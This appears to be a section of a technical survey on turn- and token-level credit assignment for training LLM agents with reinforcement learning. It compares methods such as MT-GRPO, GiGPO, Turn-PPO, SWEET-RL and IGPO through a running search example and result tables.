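Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, extend GRPO to tasks with a reward after each turn. Their method, MT-GRPO (multi-turn GRPO), normalizes the rewards for turn k across the group, just as GRPO normalizes final rewards. This gives an intermediate advantage Aᴵₖ for every turn but the last. The final reward gives the usual GRPO advantage, Aᴼ. In an episode of K turns, turn k gets the sum of its own advantage and all later ones:

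cₖ = Aᴵₖ + α · Aᴵₖ₊₁ + … + α^(K−k) · Aᴼ

The constant α, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later terms.

Suppose a search in the running example earns 0.5 if it finds the right page, and episode A skips its redundant search, so every episode has two turns. The last column shows the credits MT-GRPO gives with α = 1. The middle column shows the credits GRPO gives if the trainer merges both rewards into one total per episode.

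| Episode | Turn | GRPO on merged rewards | MT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Good search | +0.96 | +1.58 |
| A and B | Right answer | +0.96 | +1.00 |
| C | Good search | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| C | Misreading and wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| D | Bad search | −1.35 | −2.73 |
| D | Wrong answer | −1.35 | −1.00 |

With merged rewards, the misreading in C gets less than half the blame of the wrong answer in D, only because a better search came before it. But the answer can't change the search reward, which is already fixed by then. A turn should therefore get credit only for rewards that come after it begins. Including earlier rewards would add noise but no bias, because they act like a baseline.

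Wei and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which searched Wikipedia once and then answered. They rewarded the search turn for a working tool call and for finding the answer.

| Training method | Reward for finding the answer (% of maximum) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final rewards only | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, merged rewards | 74 | 33 |
| MT-GRPO | 79 | 50 |

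The run without search rewards ended with no successful tool calls. That result isn't typical, since outcome-only GRPO averaged 35.1% on seven question-answering datasets elsewhere in the paper. The comparison with merged rewards is more informative. MT-GRPO improved searching by only four points but answering by 17, which fits the argument because the answer turn no longer gets credit for an earlier reward. However, MT-GRPO also normalizes each reward separately, so the search rewards carry a different weight in the two runs.

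A turn's credit still has to include later rewards. Wei and colleagues also split episodes into single turns and trained PPO on each turn with its own reward. This averaged 29.3% on the seven datasets, compared with 44.7% for PPO on whole episodes with similar turn rewards. The split runs often earned high intermediate rewards and low final ones. Splitting also lowered the average from 43.2% to 33.5% when training used only final rewards, so the missing later rewards explain only part of the drop.

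### The cost of a fair comparison

MT-GRPO's comparison is exact only if all the turns in a group start from the same prefix. The first turns always do, but to make this true of later turns, the trainer has to sample a new group from every prefix it has reached. This takes G^(K−1) episodes for groups of G and episodes of K turns. With groups of eight, a two-turn task takes eight episodes, a four-turn task 512 and a six-turn task 32,768.

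A version that needs less compute samples ordinary episodes and compares turns by position, such as second turns with other second turns. But turns in the same position may do different jobs. In the original running example, A's second turn is the redundant search, while the second turns of B, C and D are answers. If finding the right page earns 0.5 each time, the redundant search gets an intermediate advantage of +1.73 only because the model had stopped searching in the other episodes. Wei and colleagues avoid this by instructing the model to use a fixed number of turns, but they acknowledge that this doesn't suit questions that need different numbers of searches.

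### Finding the same state in several episodes

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, look for situations that several episodes have already reached. Their method, GiGPO, samples a group of episodes from the same starting state and gives each one the ordinary GRPO advantage. It then collects every turn, at any position, in which the agent faced the same environment state, such as the same web page or room. Feng and colleagues call this an *anchor state*. Each turn in the collection has a return Gₜ, the sum of later rewards discounted by γ per turn. GiGPO normalizes these returns within the collection to get a step advantage and adds it to the episode advantage:

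cₜ = A_episode + ω · (Gₜ − mean(G)) / std(G)

The weight ω controls how much the step comparison counts. A variant replaces the standard deviation with 1. Finding the repeated states takes only a table lookup, with no extra sampling.

In Feng and colleagues' WebShop example, an agent on a page of search results opens the second item, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. Another agent on the same page clicks "next page" and eventually fails. GiGPO ranks the first item above the second because the reward came sooner after that click, and it ranks both above "next page".

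GiGPO's success rates were more than 12 points higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld and more than 9 points higher on WebShop, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Its extra computation added less than 0.002% to training time.

With γ = 0.9 and ω = 1, the running example gives these credits:

| Episode | Action | True advantage | Step advantage | GiGPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good search | +1/6 | +0.89 | +1.89 |
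| A | Redundant search | 0 | +0.42 | +1.42 |
| A | Right answer | +1/3 | +0.65 | +1.65 |
| B | Good search | +1/6 | +1.10 | +2.10 |
| B | Right answer | +1/3 | +0.65 | +1.65 |
| C | Good search | +1/6 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| C | Misreading and wrong answer | −2/3 | −1.72 | −2.72 |
| D | Bad search | −1/2 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| D | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

The step comparison adds almost nothing for the four first searches. All four start from the same state, but each gets its own episode's return, so C's good search gets the same penalty as D's bad one. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of GiGPO and raises the returns of steps in failed episodes that closely resemble steps in successful ones. Averaging over identical actions, as TEMPO's tree does, would also fix the problem here by giving all three good searches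 their true advantage of +1/6.

The step comparison is more useful on the page that the good search finds. That page occurs four times because A returns to it after the redundant search. Three of the four visits lead to success, so the misreading stands out. The redundant search gets less credit than the right answer only because the discount favors short episodes.

### When states rarely repeat

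No other episode reached the page where D gave its wrong answer, so the mean return there is D's own return, and subtracting it leaves a step advantage of 0. If no state repeats after the first turn, GiGPO gives later turns the same credit as GRPO does.

Feng and colleagues note that many repeated states come from loops and ineffective actions. If the policy learns to avoid these, GiGPO may have fewer turns to compare late in training, though the paper doesn't report this. Exact repeats are also rare in free text. *STAPO* (2026) requires structured observations to match exactly, but free-text observations only need to be similar enough.

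Even when the current states of two turns match exactly, the agent may have reached them in different ways. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared GiGPO's step advantages with advantages computed from turns that shared both the current state and the recent history in the prompt. GiGPO's advantages differed noticeably from these, and GRPO's differed more. But few turns shared the same history, and their groups were small.

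This bias in the advantages cancels in the average update, because a group average that is wrong for one history still works as a baseline there. It does not cancel when an episode visits a state twice, as A does, because the return from the second visit depends on what the agent did at the first. The inaccurate baseline also adds noise in small batches.

HGPO, the remedy from He and colleagues, computes a turn's advantage within each of several nested groups. The broadest group requires only the same current state, and the narrowest also requires the same previous K states. HGPO then averages these advantages, giving more weight to groups with more shared history. It did better than GiGPO on ALFWorld and WebShop with the same episodes. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares only turns with the same history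 and uses statistics from the whole batch to estimate progress between states. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that stricter matching can leave only a few episodes for judging an action, so a large difference in outcomes may be due to chance.

### Matching actions instead of states

GiGPO is hard to apply to command-line agents because nearly every observation can be unique. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) matches commands instead. Its method, A³, parses each shell command into a syntax tree and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into another. It then groups episodes with similar command histories and compares the average reward after each kind of next command with the average for the whole group. If A³ sorted the four searches correctly, this difference would be +1/6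 for all three good ones, including C's. But the measure emphasizes structure over literal text, so it might treat a good and a bad query as the same command.

Su and Wen trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on file and data tasks. On one set of questions about files, GiGPO scored 24.0%, HGPO 23.5%, and GSPO, which uses only episode-level credit, 25.5%. State matching gave no benefit there, as one would expect if states rarely repeat. A³ scored 46.5% on the same questions, but on a set of operating-system tasks it scored 58.6%, below GSPO's 61.4%.

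For search agents, *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats two searches as the same action if the documents they retrieve overlap substantially. The agent periodically replaces its history with a summary that cites the turns it found important. In successful episodes, cited turns get extra positive credit, and more if at least two successes and no failures cite a matching turn. The extra credit disappears if a failed episode also cites a matching turn. Turns cited by at least two failures and no successes can get extra blame.

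These weights change the size of a turn's credit but never its sign. In the running example, if every episode cited its first search, all four would keep their GRPO credits, because both successes and a failure cite the good search and only one failure cites the bad one. With larger groups, the method beat the best competing method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so those leads amount to about seven and five questions. The method also led by 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research benchmarks.

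ProAS, the method of Ding and colleagues, shifts blame between turns within a failed episode. For each turn, it counts the steps from that turn onward that made no progress, divides this count by its average over the episode, and multiplies the turn's blame by the result. For D, this gives the bad search −1.33 and the wrong answer −0.67, which is closer to the truth than −1 for both. For C, both turns keep a credit of −1. The good search made progress, but its count includes the misreading after it, so both turns have a count of 1. Added to GiGPO, ProAS reached 94.3% on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model.

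### When the number of turns shifts the baseline

Even without turn rewards, splitting an episode into turns can unintentionally change the credit. Some multi-turn versions of GRPO copy the final reward to every turn and then compute the mean and standard deviation over all turns, so longer episodes have more weight in both. In the running example, five turns belong to successful episodes and four to failed ones. The mean is 5/9 instead of 1/2, and the standard deviation is √(5/9 × 4/9) ≈ 0.50. Every turn in A and B gets +0.89, and every turn in C and D gets −1.12. B receives less credit than before because A searched twice.

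*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version of GRPO with this normalization. The paper calls this version MT-GRPO, but unlike Wei and colleagues' method, it has only a final reward. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with it to solve math problems by running code improved at first, then became less accurate than a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

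The study attributes the decline to the total credit on tool-call tokens. With this normalization, the total is negative exactly when failed episodes contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. In the running example, successful episodes have three searches in five turns and failed ones have two in four. If every search call has the same length, the total is +0.45 times the number of tokens in one call. If C and D had each searched once more before failing, the failed episodes would have four searches in six turns, and the total would be −0.37 times that number.

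This got worse because the model tended to call the tool again after an error, which added calls to episodes that later failed. Averaging the loss over all tokens also made it worse by giving longer failed episodes more weight. This weighting alone turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

However, a negative total doesn't prove that the update makes useful tool calls less likely. A higher baseline makes the total more negative but leaves the average update unchanged. The rate of tool use also stayed stable, which suggests that the problem was more the quality of the calls than the decision to make them.

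The study's remedy, TACA, has three parts:

- If the average credit of tool-call tokens for a prompt is negative, TACA raises all of them equally until the average is zero.
- It compares the average rewards of episodes with and without tools on the same prompt, then shifts the credit of the tokens that open a tool call or a direct answer toward the better option.
- It trains the model to imitate tool calls from earlier successful episodes.

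The increase in the first part isn't a baseline, because only tool calls receive it. It favors them whether or not they help, which makes the comparison in the second part important. TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests for all four models:

| Model | GRPO with turn-weighted normalization (%) | TACA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6 | 33.2 |
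| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.0 |

On WebShop, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 67.2% of the time with TACA, 65.0% with GiGPO and 56.8% with the GRPO baseline. Without the imitation term, TACA averaged 30.2% on mathematics, 1.6 points above the baseline. The credit corrections alone therefore produce a modest gain, and much of the full improvement depends on the extra imitation.

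### Calibrating rewards for tool calls

Turn rewards can also go wrong because the developer guesses which calls deserve them. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained airline customer-service agents on Tau-Bench, where a language model plays the customer and a program checks the final state of the database. They first gave 1.0 for a call that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for a call that only looked something up and 0.1 for other changes to the database. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed 58% of test conversations before training, 54% after training with these rewards and 68% after training with final rewards only.

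They then checked 5,952 training episodes to see which calls were associated with success. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed episodes, so their reward was unrelated to the outcome. The reward was also too small to have the intended effect. Lookups had an average turn advantage of +0.05, but adding the outcome advantage brought their average credit to −0.65.

Modecrua and colleagues set the lookup reward to 0 and changed the reward for unmatched database changes to −0.1. They also replaced MT-GRPO's sum with a normalized discounted return plus 0.3 times the outcome advantage. The procedure repeats this check on new episodes until each kind of call gets credit in the intended direction. The resulting pass rate was 69.5%.

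The evidence for calibrated rewards is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap between the first two trained models to different learning rates. The calibrated run beat the run that used only final rewards by 1.5 points, or three of 200 test conversations. Still, the check is easy to run and would have exposed the useless lookup reward before training. But it measures correlation, so a call that agents make mainly in difficult cases could look harmful even when it helps.

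### From turns to tokens

After assigning credit to a turn, the trainer still has to divide it among the turn's tokens. If the trainer copies the credit to each token and averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, a turn with 300 tokens counts ten times as much as one with 30. Giving tokens different amounts of credit also risks changing the turn's total credit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, use a small critic with two outputs, one predicting value before each turn and one before each token. They compute an advantage at both levels and combine them:

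c = A_turn + α · (A_token − average of A_token over the turn)

The part in parentheses averages zero over the turn, so the tokens' average credit always equals the turn advantage. For example, if a turn's advantage is −0.6 and its three tokens have advantages of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9, the token average is −0.4. With α = 1, the tokens get credits of −0.3, −0.4 and −1.1, which average −0.6. A token's credit can still have the opposite sign to the turn's.

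VETTA sets γ = λ = 1 for tokens, so later rewards count the same for every token in a turn and cancel in the subtraction. What remains depends only on the critic's predictions, so the division of credit within a turn is only as good as the critic. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with VETTA succeeded on 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 76.0% of WebShop tasks. The critic used only the first two layers of the pretrained model, and in tests with a smaller model this worked better than using all 28 layers.

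*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes FACTOR, which first sets each turn's credit and then multiplies it by a weight for each token. The turn credits are TD errors from a value predictor, which learns from a few continuations per episode. FACTOR sets the starting value to the group baseline and the final value to 0, so the turn credits always add up to the episode's advantage, even if the predictions in between are wrong.

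To set the token weights, a frozen copy of the policy recomputes the probability of each token in the action, this time with the environment's response in its context. Tokens that become more likely get a larger share of the turn's credit if it is positive, and tokens that become less likely get a larger share if it is negative. The weights are never negative and average 1. Suppose the misreading in C has four tokens and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.8. Its credit of −2/3 then becomes −0.27 for three tokens and −1.87 for the one with the wrong year. The loss is averaged over the tokens of each action and then over actions, so longer actions no longer count more. All this applies only to the action's tokens, and the reasoning before them still gets the whole episode's advantage.

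With a 7-billion-parameter model, FACTOR beat an earlier method that also used hindsight by 2.2 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. It needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment and 25% more time, but it still scored higher when Ma and colleagues gave the other method the same computing time. Replacing the separate turn credits with the episode's advantage lowered the three scores by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points, respectively. Removing the hindsight weights lowered the score by 1.6 points on WebShop and 2.1 on ScienceWorld but raised it slightly on ALFWorld. Turn credit is therefore the better choice for a developer who can add only one of the two refinements.

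## Scoring turns with critics and judges

GiGPO and MT-GRPO compare a turn with other turns from the same group of episodes, which gives little information about the turn when the episodes share no states. A learned critic or a language model judge can score a turn that occurs only once. Some critics and judges also use the reference answer, which group comparison uses only to compute the final reward.

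### ArCHer's two levels

*ArCHer* set the pattern for turn-level critics in 2024. Its upper level treats each whole response as one action and trains a critic with two outputs. Q(s, a) predicts the final reward if the policy gives response a in state s, and V(s) predicts it before the policy has chosen a response. Training reduces two squared errors:

(Q(s, a) − r − γ · V(s′))² and (V(s) − Q(s, a′))²

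Here r is the reward for the turn, usually 0 until the last turn, and s′ is the state after the tool or user has replied. The current policy writes a new response, a′, for s. The trainer never sends a′ to the environment, because Q can score it directly. V therefore reflects the current policy even when the episodes come from older policies, so ArCHer can store past episodes and reuse them. PPO discards its episodes after each round of updates.

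At the lower level, the policy writes the response token by token, and every token gets the credit Q(s, a) − V(s). With a perfect critic, the good search in the running example gets its true advantage of +1/6 in every episode, including episode C.

One test was Twenty Questions, where the agent loses a point for each question until it guesses a hidden word. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to bring the average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The worst possible score is −20, so this hundredfold difference covers only early progress. The ratio also may not carry over to current models, because the main experiments used GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters. In a smaller test with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ArCHer learned faster than with GPT-2.

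The paper also gives a theoretical reason to score whole responses. Its upper bound on the squared error of the estimated advantages is γ√L times as large for a token-level critic, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a response. For 64 tokens and γ = 0.95, the factor is 7.6. This fits the finding that token-level PPO learned slowly, although a looser bound doesn't prove a larger error.

### Turn-PPO: one response, one action

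Turn-PPO (Li et al.) applies the same idea to ordinary PPO. Its critic predicts a value only at the end of each prompt or tool output, and GAE then runs over turns instead of tokens. It uses as much compute as token-level PPO.

Applying λ and γ per turn instead of per token makes them much easier to set. Li and colleagues got good results with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. In a ten-turn episode, these values give the last TD error a weight of about 0.35 in the first turn's advantage. Token-level PPO needed both values at 1.0, since lower values shrink the weight with every token.

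Turn-PPO also clips whole responses. The probability ratio of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. If each token of a 100-token response becomes 0.2% more likely, the ratio reaches 1.22 and exceeds the usual limit of 1.2. A turn with positive credit then drops out of the update. Li and colleagues regard this as protection against unstable steps, but long responses also drop out after smaller changes per token than short ones.

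The method was tested on WebShop, where the reward reflects how well the agent's purchase matches the request, and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The table gives average rewards, which are not comparable between the two tasks.

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
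| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO leads by at most 0.03 on WebShop. Its clear gains are on Sokoban, where a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Turn-PPO changes both the critic and the clipping, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

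Li and colleagues tried to stop GRPO from crashing in the WebShop setting. Removing the division by the standard deviation didn't help, nor did removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Using more questions with fewer attempts at each only delayed the crash. They attribute the crash to uniform credit and noisy advantage estimates. Token-level PPO didn't crash, so a critic was enough to keep training stable here, even without turn-level actions. But PPO was sensitive to its settings, and its critic needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's.

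### Step scorers for agents

Two separate projects call their method AgentPRM. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trains a process reward model on targets computed from sampled continuations and uses it to improve the policy. Trained this way, models with 3 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o on ALFWorld. A variant learns step rewards from demonstrations and doesn't need final rewards.

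The other *AgentPRM* (2025) scores each step's promise and progress, and can guide a search over possible actions when the agent is in use. According to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), AgentPRM estimates its targets from TD errors combined with GAE, which avoids a separate set of continuations for every step but makes the targets depend on the model's own predictions.

### SWEET-RL: a critic with the reference solution

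An agent often lacks a fact that the developer has. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark built around this situation. In its programming task, the agent gets a vague description of a Python function and can question a simulated user for up to ten rounds. The user is a language model with access to the reference code. Ten hidden tests then check the agent's function, and the reward is 1 only if it passes them all. In the design task, the agent tries to reproduce a web page from the user's comments on its drafts.

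SWEET-RL gives the reference solution to the critic and withholds it from the policy. The critic is itself a language model. It scores tokens by the same kind of log-probability ratio as PRIME, but with the reference solution in the context, and a turn's score is the average over its tokens. The critic learns from pairs of episodes on the same task, and training raises the total score of the more successful one relative to the other. This makes sense because the advantages in an episode add up to its reward minus the starting value, which is the same for both episodes. (The argument assumes a deterministic environment.)

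Next, the policy writes 16 candidate responses for each turn and the critic ranks them. The trainer picks one from the top half and one from the bottom half, then uses DPO (direct preference optimization) to make the first more likely relative to the second. This stage needs no new conversations.

A critic with the answer might seem likely to blame the agent for things it couldn't know. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for an exact critic and an ordinary policy gradient, such errors cancel on average. Suppose 60% of users want a function that removes duplicates and 40% want to keep them, but the request doesn't mention duplicates. The policy asks half the time and otherwise guesses "remove". Asking leads to success 90% of the time, while guessing succeeds only if the guess is right. An exact critic that knows the requirement gives these advantages:

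| Hidden requirement | Share of tasks | Asking | Guessing "remove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 60% | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Keep duplicates | 40% | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Average | | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The guess scores higher in most tasks, but asking correctly scores higher on average. A critic without the reference would have to learn those averages from the conversation alone, which is harder.

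However, the proof does not cover SWEET-RL's ranking step. Ranking keeps the order of the responses but discards how much better one is than another. In the example, guessing ranks above asking in 60% of tasks, so training on ranked pairs could teach the policy to guess. The risk is greatest when one hidden requirement is much more common than the others and asking sometimes fails.

In practice, SWEET-RL did well. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the last column gives how often its page was closer to the reference than GPT-4o's:

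| Training method | Programming success (%) | Design win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Imitating successful episodes | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| DPO on whole episodes | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 48.2 |

GPT-4o also scored 40.4% on programming. Without the reference solution, SWEET-RL's programming score fell to 31.2%, below DPO on whole episodes, so turn-level scoring alone doesn't explain the gain. The critic also needs enough data. With 3,000 training episodes, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO on whole episodes, and it overtook DPO only with more data.

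### IGPO: credit for making the answer more likely

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, use the reference answer without training a critic. Their method, IGPO, asks how likely the policy would be to write the correct answer if it had to answer immediately. A turn's reward is the change in the log-probability of that answer:

rₜ = log π(answer | history after turn t) − log π(answer | history before turn t)

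When an answer has several tokens, IGPO averages the log-probability over them. It can compute the values for every turn in one pass by appending copies of the answer to the episode and letting each copy attend only to the text up to its own turn.

Suppose the policy in the running example gives the right year a probability of 0.10 before searching, 0.60 after a good search and 0.05 after a bad one. The good search earns log(0.60/0.10) = +1.79, the bad search earns −0.69 and the redundant search earns 0. IGPO normalizes these rewards across all searches in the group, and the final rewards separately. As in MT-GRPO, a turn's credit also includes all later normalized rewards. Wang and colleagues did not discount these later rewards in their experiments.

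| Episode | Action | Information gain | Normalized reward | IGPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good search | +1.79 | +0.80 | +0.92 |
| A | Redundant search | 0 | −0.87 | +0.13 |
| A | Right answer | – | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| B | Good search | +1.79 | +0.80 | +1.80 |
| B | Right answer | – | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| C | Good search | +1.79 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| C | Misreading and wrong answer | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |
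| D | Bad search | −0.69 | −1.52 | −2.52 |
| D | Wrong answer | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The good search in C now gets −0.20, while GRPO gave it −1. The redundant search gets little credit because of the normalization, although the final reward doesn't penalize it. Before normalization, the gains in an episode add up to the total change in log-probability, so an empty search adds nothing. Subtracting the group's average gain gives every empty search a penalty of 0.87. In a group where searches lower the answer's probability on average, an empty search would get a bonus instead.

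*A²TGPO* (2026) criticizes IGPO for comparing gains from different positions in an episode and for letting the credits spread out as they accumulate. *A²TGPO* instead normalizes each turn's gain against those of other turns in the same position and rescales the accumulated credits. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) treats information gain as a form of potential-based shaping and reports an 11.8% improvement in exact-match score over PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model.

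Information gain also measures something different from an advantage. A rise in the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 earns the same reward as a rise from 0.1 to 1, although the first rise barely affects the chance of success. A search can be useful without immediately making the answer more likely. If a question asks where a bridge's architect was born, finding the architect's name may leave the answer's probability unchanged, in which case IGPO credits that search only through the gains of later turns.

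Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on seven question-answering datasets. Scores measure word overlap with the reference answer:

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

They attribute the small model's larger gain to groups in which all episodes get the same final reward, because information gain still varies between turns in those groups. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having any usable signal in such groups, not from more accurate credit. Comparing the methods only on groups with mixed outcomes would help separate the two effects.

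IGPO requires a known answer. *InfoPO* (2026), designed for agents that have to question users, doesn't need one. It masks the user's reply and measures how much the agent's next action changes. It gives this signal more weight when final rewards barely vary within a group. But a misleading reply can change the next action as much as a helpful one. InfoPO would probably give credit for the page about the wrong bridge in D, although IGPO penalized the search that found it.

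### Bad decisions, missing facts and sensible exploration

A turn before a failure can look bad for quite different reasons, and each calls for different credit.

- *A decision error* is a worse choice than the agent could have made with the information it had. In C, the page gives the opening year and the model reports the year construction began. The answer deserves the blame.
- *An information gap* means that the agent lacked a fact it needed. If the function's description never mentions duplicates and the user can't be reached, a wrong guess about them is no worse than any other equally likely guess. If the agent could have asked, the blame belongs to the decision not to.
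- *A sensible exploratory call* was worth making but found nothing useful.

Exploratory calls are easy to misjudge because their results depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent with a 50% chance of success checks an archive that has a 50% chance of holding the record it needs. Its chance of success rises to 90% if the record is there and falls to 40% if it isn't, because the agent has used up a turn. On average the call raises the chance of success to 65%, so its advantage is +0.15. Turn-PPO with an exact critic and λ = 0 would give the call +0.40 when it finds the record and −0.10 when it doesn't. These average +0.15, but a developer who looks at one failed call could conclude that the agent should stop checking archives. ArCHer's Q scores the call before the result arrives, so the call's advantage would be +0.15 in both cases.

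### What language-model judges add

A judge can detect that a tool call names the wrong bridge, even if no other episode contains that call. Like CAPO's judge of reasoning steps, it needs no extra training, and it can explain its score. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* mentions that Web-Shepherd checks agents' web-navigation steps against a list of subgoals, and that SWE-PRM uses proprietary models to score agents' steps in software engineering.

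Judges could be especially useful for correcting the negative credit that GRPO assigns to good turns in failed episodes. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) finds many such turns in search agents' training data and adjusts negative credit according to whether each intermediate step was correct. In the running example, this would reduce the negative credit for C's good search.

A judge can give high scores to work that only looks competent. Zhou and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter judge choose among candidate responses at each turn. Although the judge had the conversation and the reference solution, its choices raised the success rate only slightly, and they often depended on length and format rather than usefulness. The trained critic in SWEET-RL, built on a model of the same size, was much better at this task. A larger judge would probably also do better.

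A judge that reads the whole episode also has the opposite problem. Once it sees from the reference that the user wanted to keep duplicates, it treats an earlier wrong guess as an obvious mistake. SWEET-RL's critic can make the same error in a single task, but an exact critic also gives matching positive credit when the guess is right. A judge's errors are not guaranteed to balance this way.

One possible safeguard is to ask the judge for two judgments. For the first, the judge gets only the agent's context from before the turn and rates the action against the available alternatives. For the second, it gets the result and the reference and identifies any missing fact. The trainer then assigns blame only if the judge found the decision bad in the first judgment. This suggestion is untested and would double the number of judge calls.

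Even a perfect reader can't recover information missing from the transcript. Zhang shows that two environments can produce identical transcripts and rewards even though the same action helps in one and harms in the other. When hidden state affects both actions and results, developers need access to that state or a way to rerun the turn from it.

### What each method needs

| Method | Reference answer beyond the final reward | Repeated states | Extra model | Characteristic error |
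|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | No | Yes | No | Rewards rare actions that happened to succeed |
| ArCHer, Turn-PPO | No | No | Critic | Repeats the critic's mistakes |
| SWEET-RL | Yes | No | Critic | Can favor a lucky guess over a question |
| IGPO | Yes | No | No | Undervalues progress that doesn't yet reveal the answer |
| Language-model judge | Optional | No | Judge | Gives high scores to plausible work |

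Repeated states don't guarantee accurate credit. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzes a state where GiGPO has several samples of a good action and one of a bad action. The bad action gets the higher step advantage whenever it succeeds and at least one good sample fails. With four good samples that each succeed 80% of the time and a bad one that succeeds 20%, this happens in about 12% of groups. A critic learns from many batches, so a single lucky success affects it less.

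For search questions with short, fixed answers, IGPO is the easiest of these methods to add to GRPO, since it needs neither a critic nor repeated states. Turn-PPO suits tasks where the agent can attempt each problem only once, because it doesn't need a group of attempts at the same problem. In Li and colleagues' tests, PPO worked best with a single attempt per problem. SWEET-RL is a better fit when past conversations are plentiful, new ones are hard to collect, and each comes with a reference solution. Judges are most useful when a task has none of these resources, though their scores are also hardest to check in that case.

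## Older credit-assignment methods and what carries over

Researchers worked on delayed rewards in games and control problems for decades before anyone trained language models with reinforcement learning. Four families of their methods now have language-model versions. Eligibility traces pass credit back to earlier actions. Return redistribution moves the final reward to the steps that contributed to it. Hindsight methods estimate how likely an action was, given the outcome. Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened without the action.

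Most of the older work assumed an agent that starts by acting at random, picks from a handful of actions and often returns to the same states. A language model starts competent, its actions can be hundreds of tokens long, and its prefixes almost never repeat. But a trainer can restart a text from any point and sample another continuation, and so measure some things the older methods had to infer.

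### Eligibility traces

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, introduced TD(λ), which updates earlier predictions whenever a later one turns out to be wrong. It keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of what the agent recently did. In a policy gradient, the trace at step t is

eₜ = γλ · eₜ₋₁ + ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

and the update is the sum of δₜ · eₜ, where δₜ is the TD error. This is the GAE update with its terms regrouped. GAE looks forward from an action to later errors, while a trace looks back from an error to earlier actions.

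Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, bring traces to GRPO. (Despite the name, their method is unrelated to λ-GRPO, which learns how to weight tokens.) GRPO has no critic and therefore no TD errors, so they put the episode's ordinary GRPO credit in place of every δₜ. With γ = 1 and before any clipping, a token with n tokens left, counting itself, then gets

credit × (1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ)

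With λ = 0.99 and a response of 256 tokens, the first token gets about 92 times the weight of the last. These weights depend only on position, so in episode C of the running example, the good search would get more blame than the misreading after it.

A variant multiplies each token's loss by the sum of the trace weights up to that token, which favors late tokens instead. The two versions performed about equally well on average, so the gains probably owe little to which tokens get more weight. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests:

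| Model | GRPO (%) | GRPO-λ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 33.5 | 36.3 |
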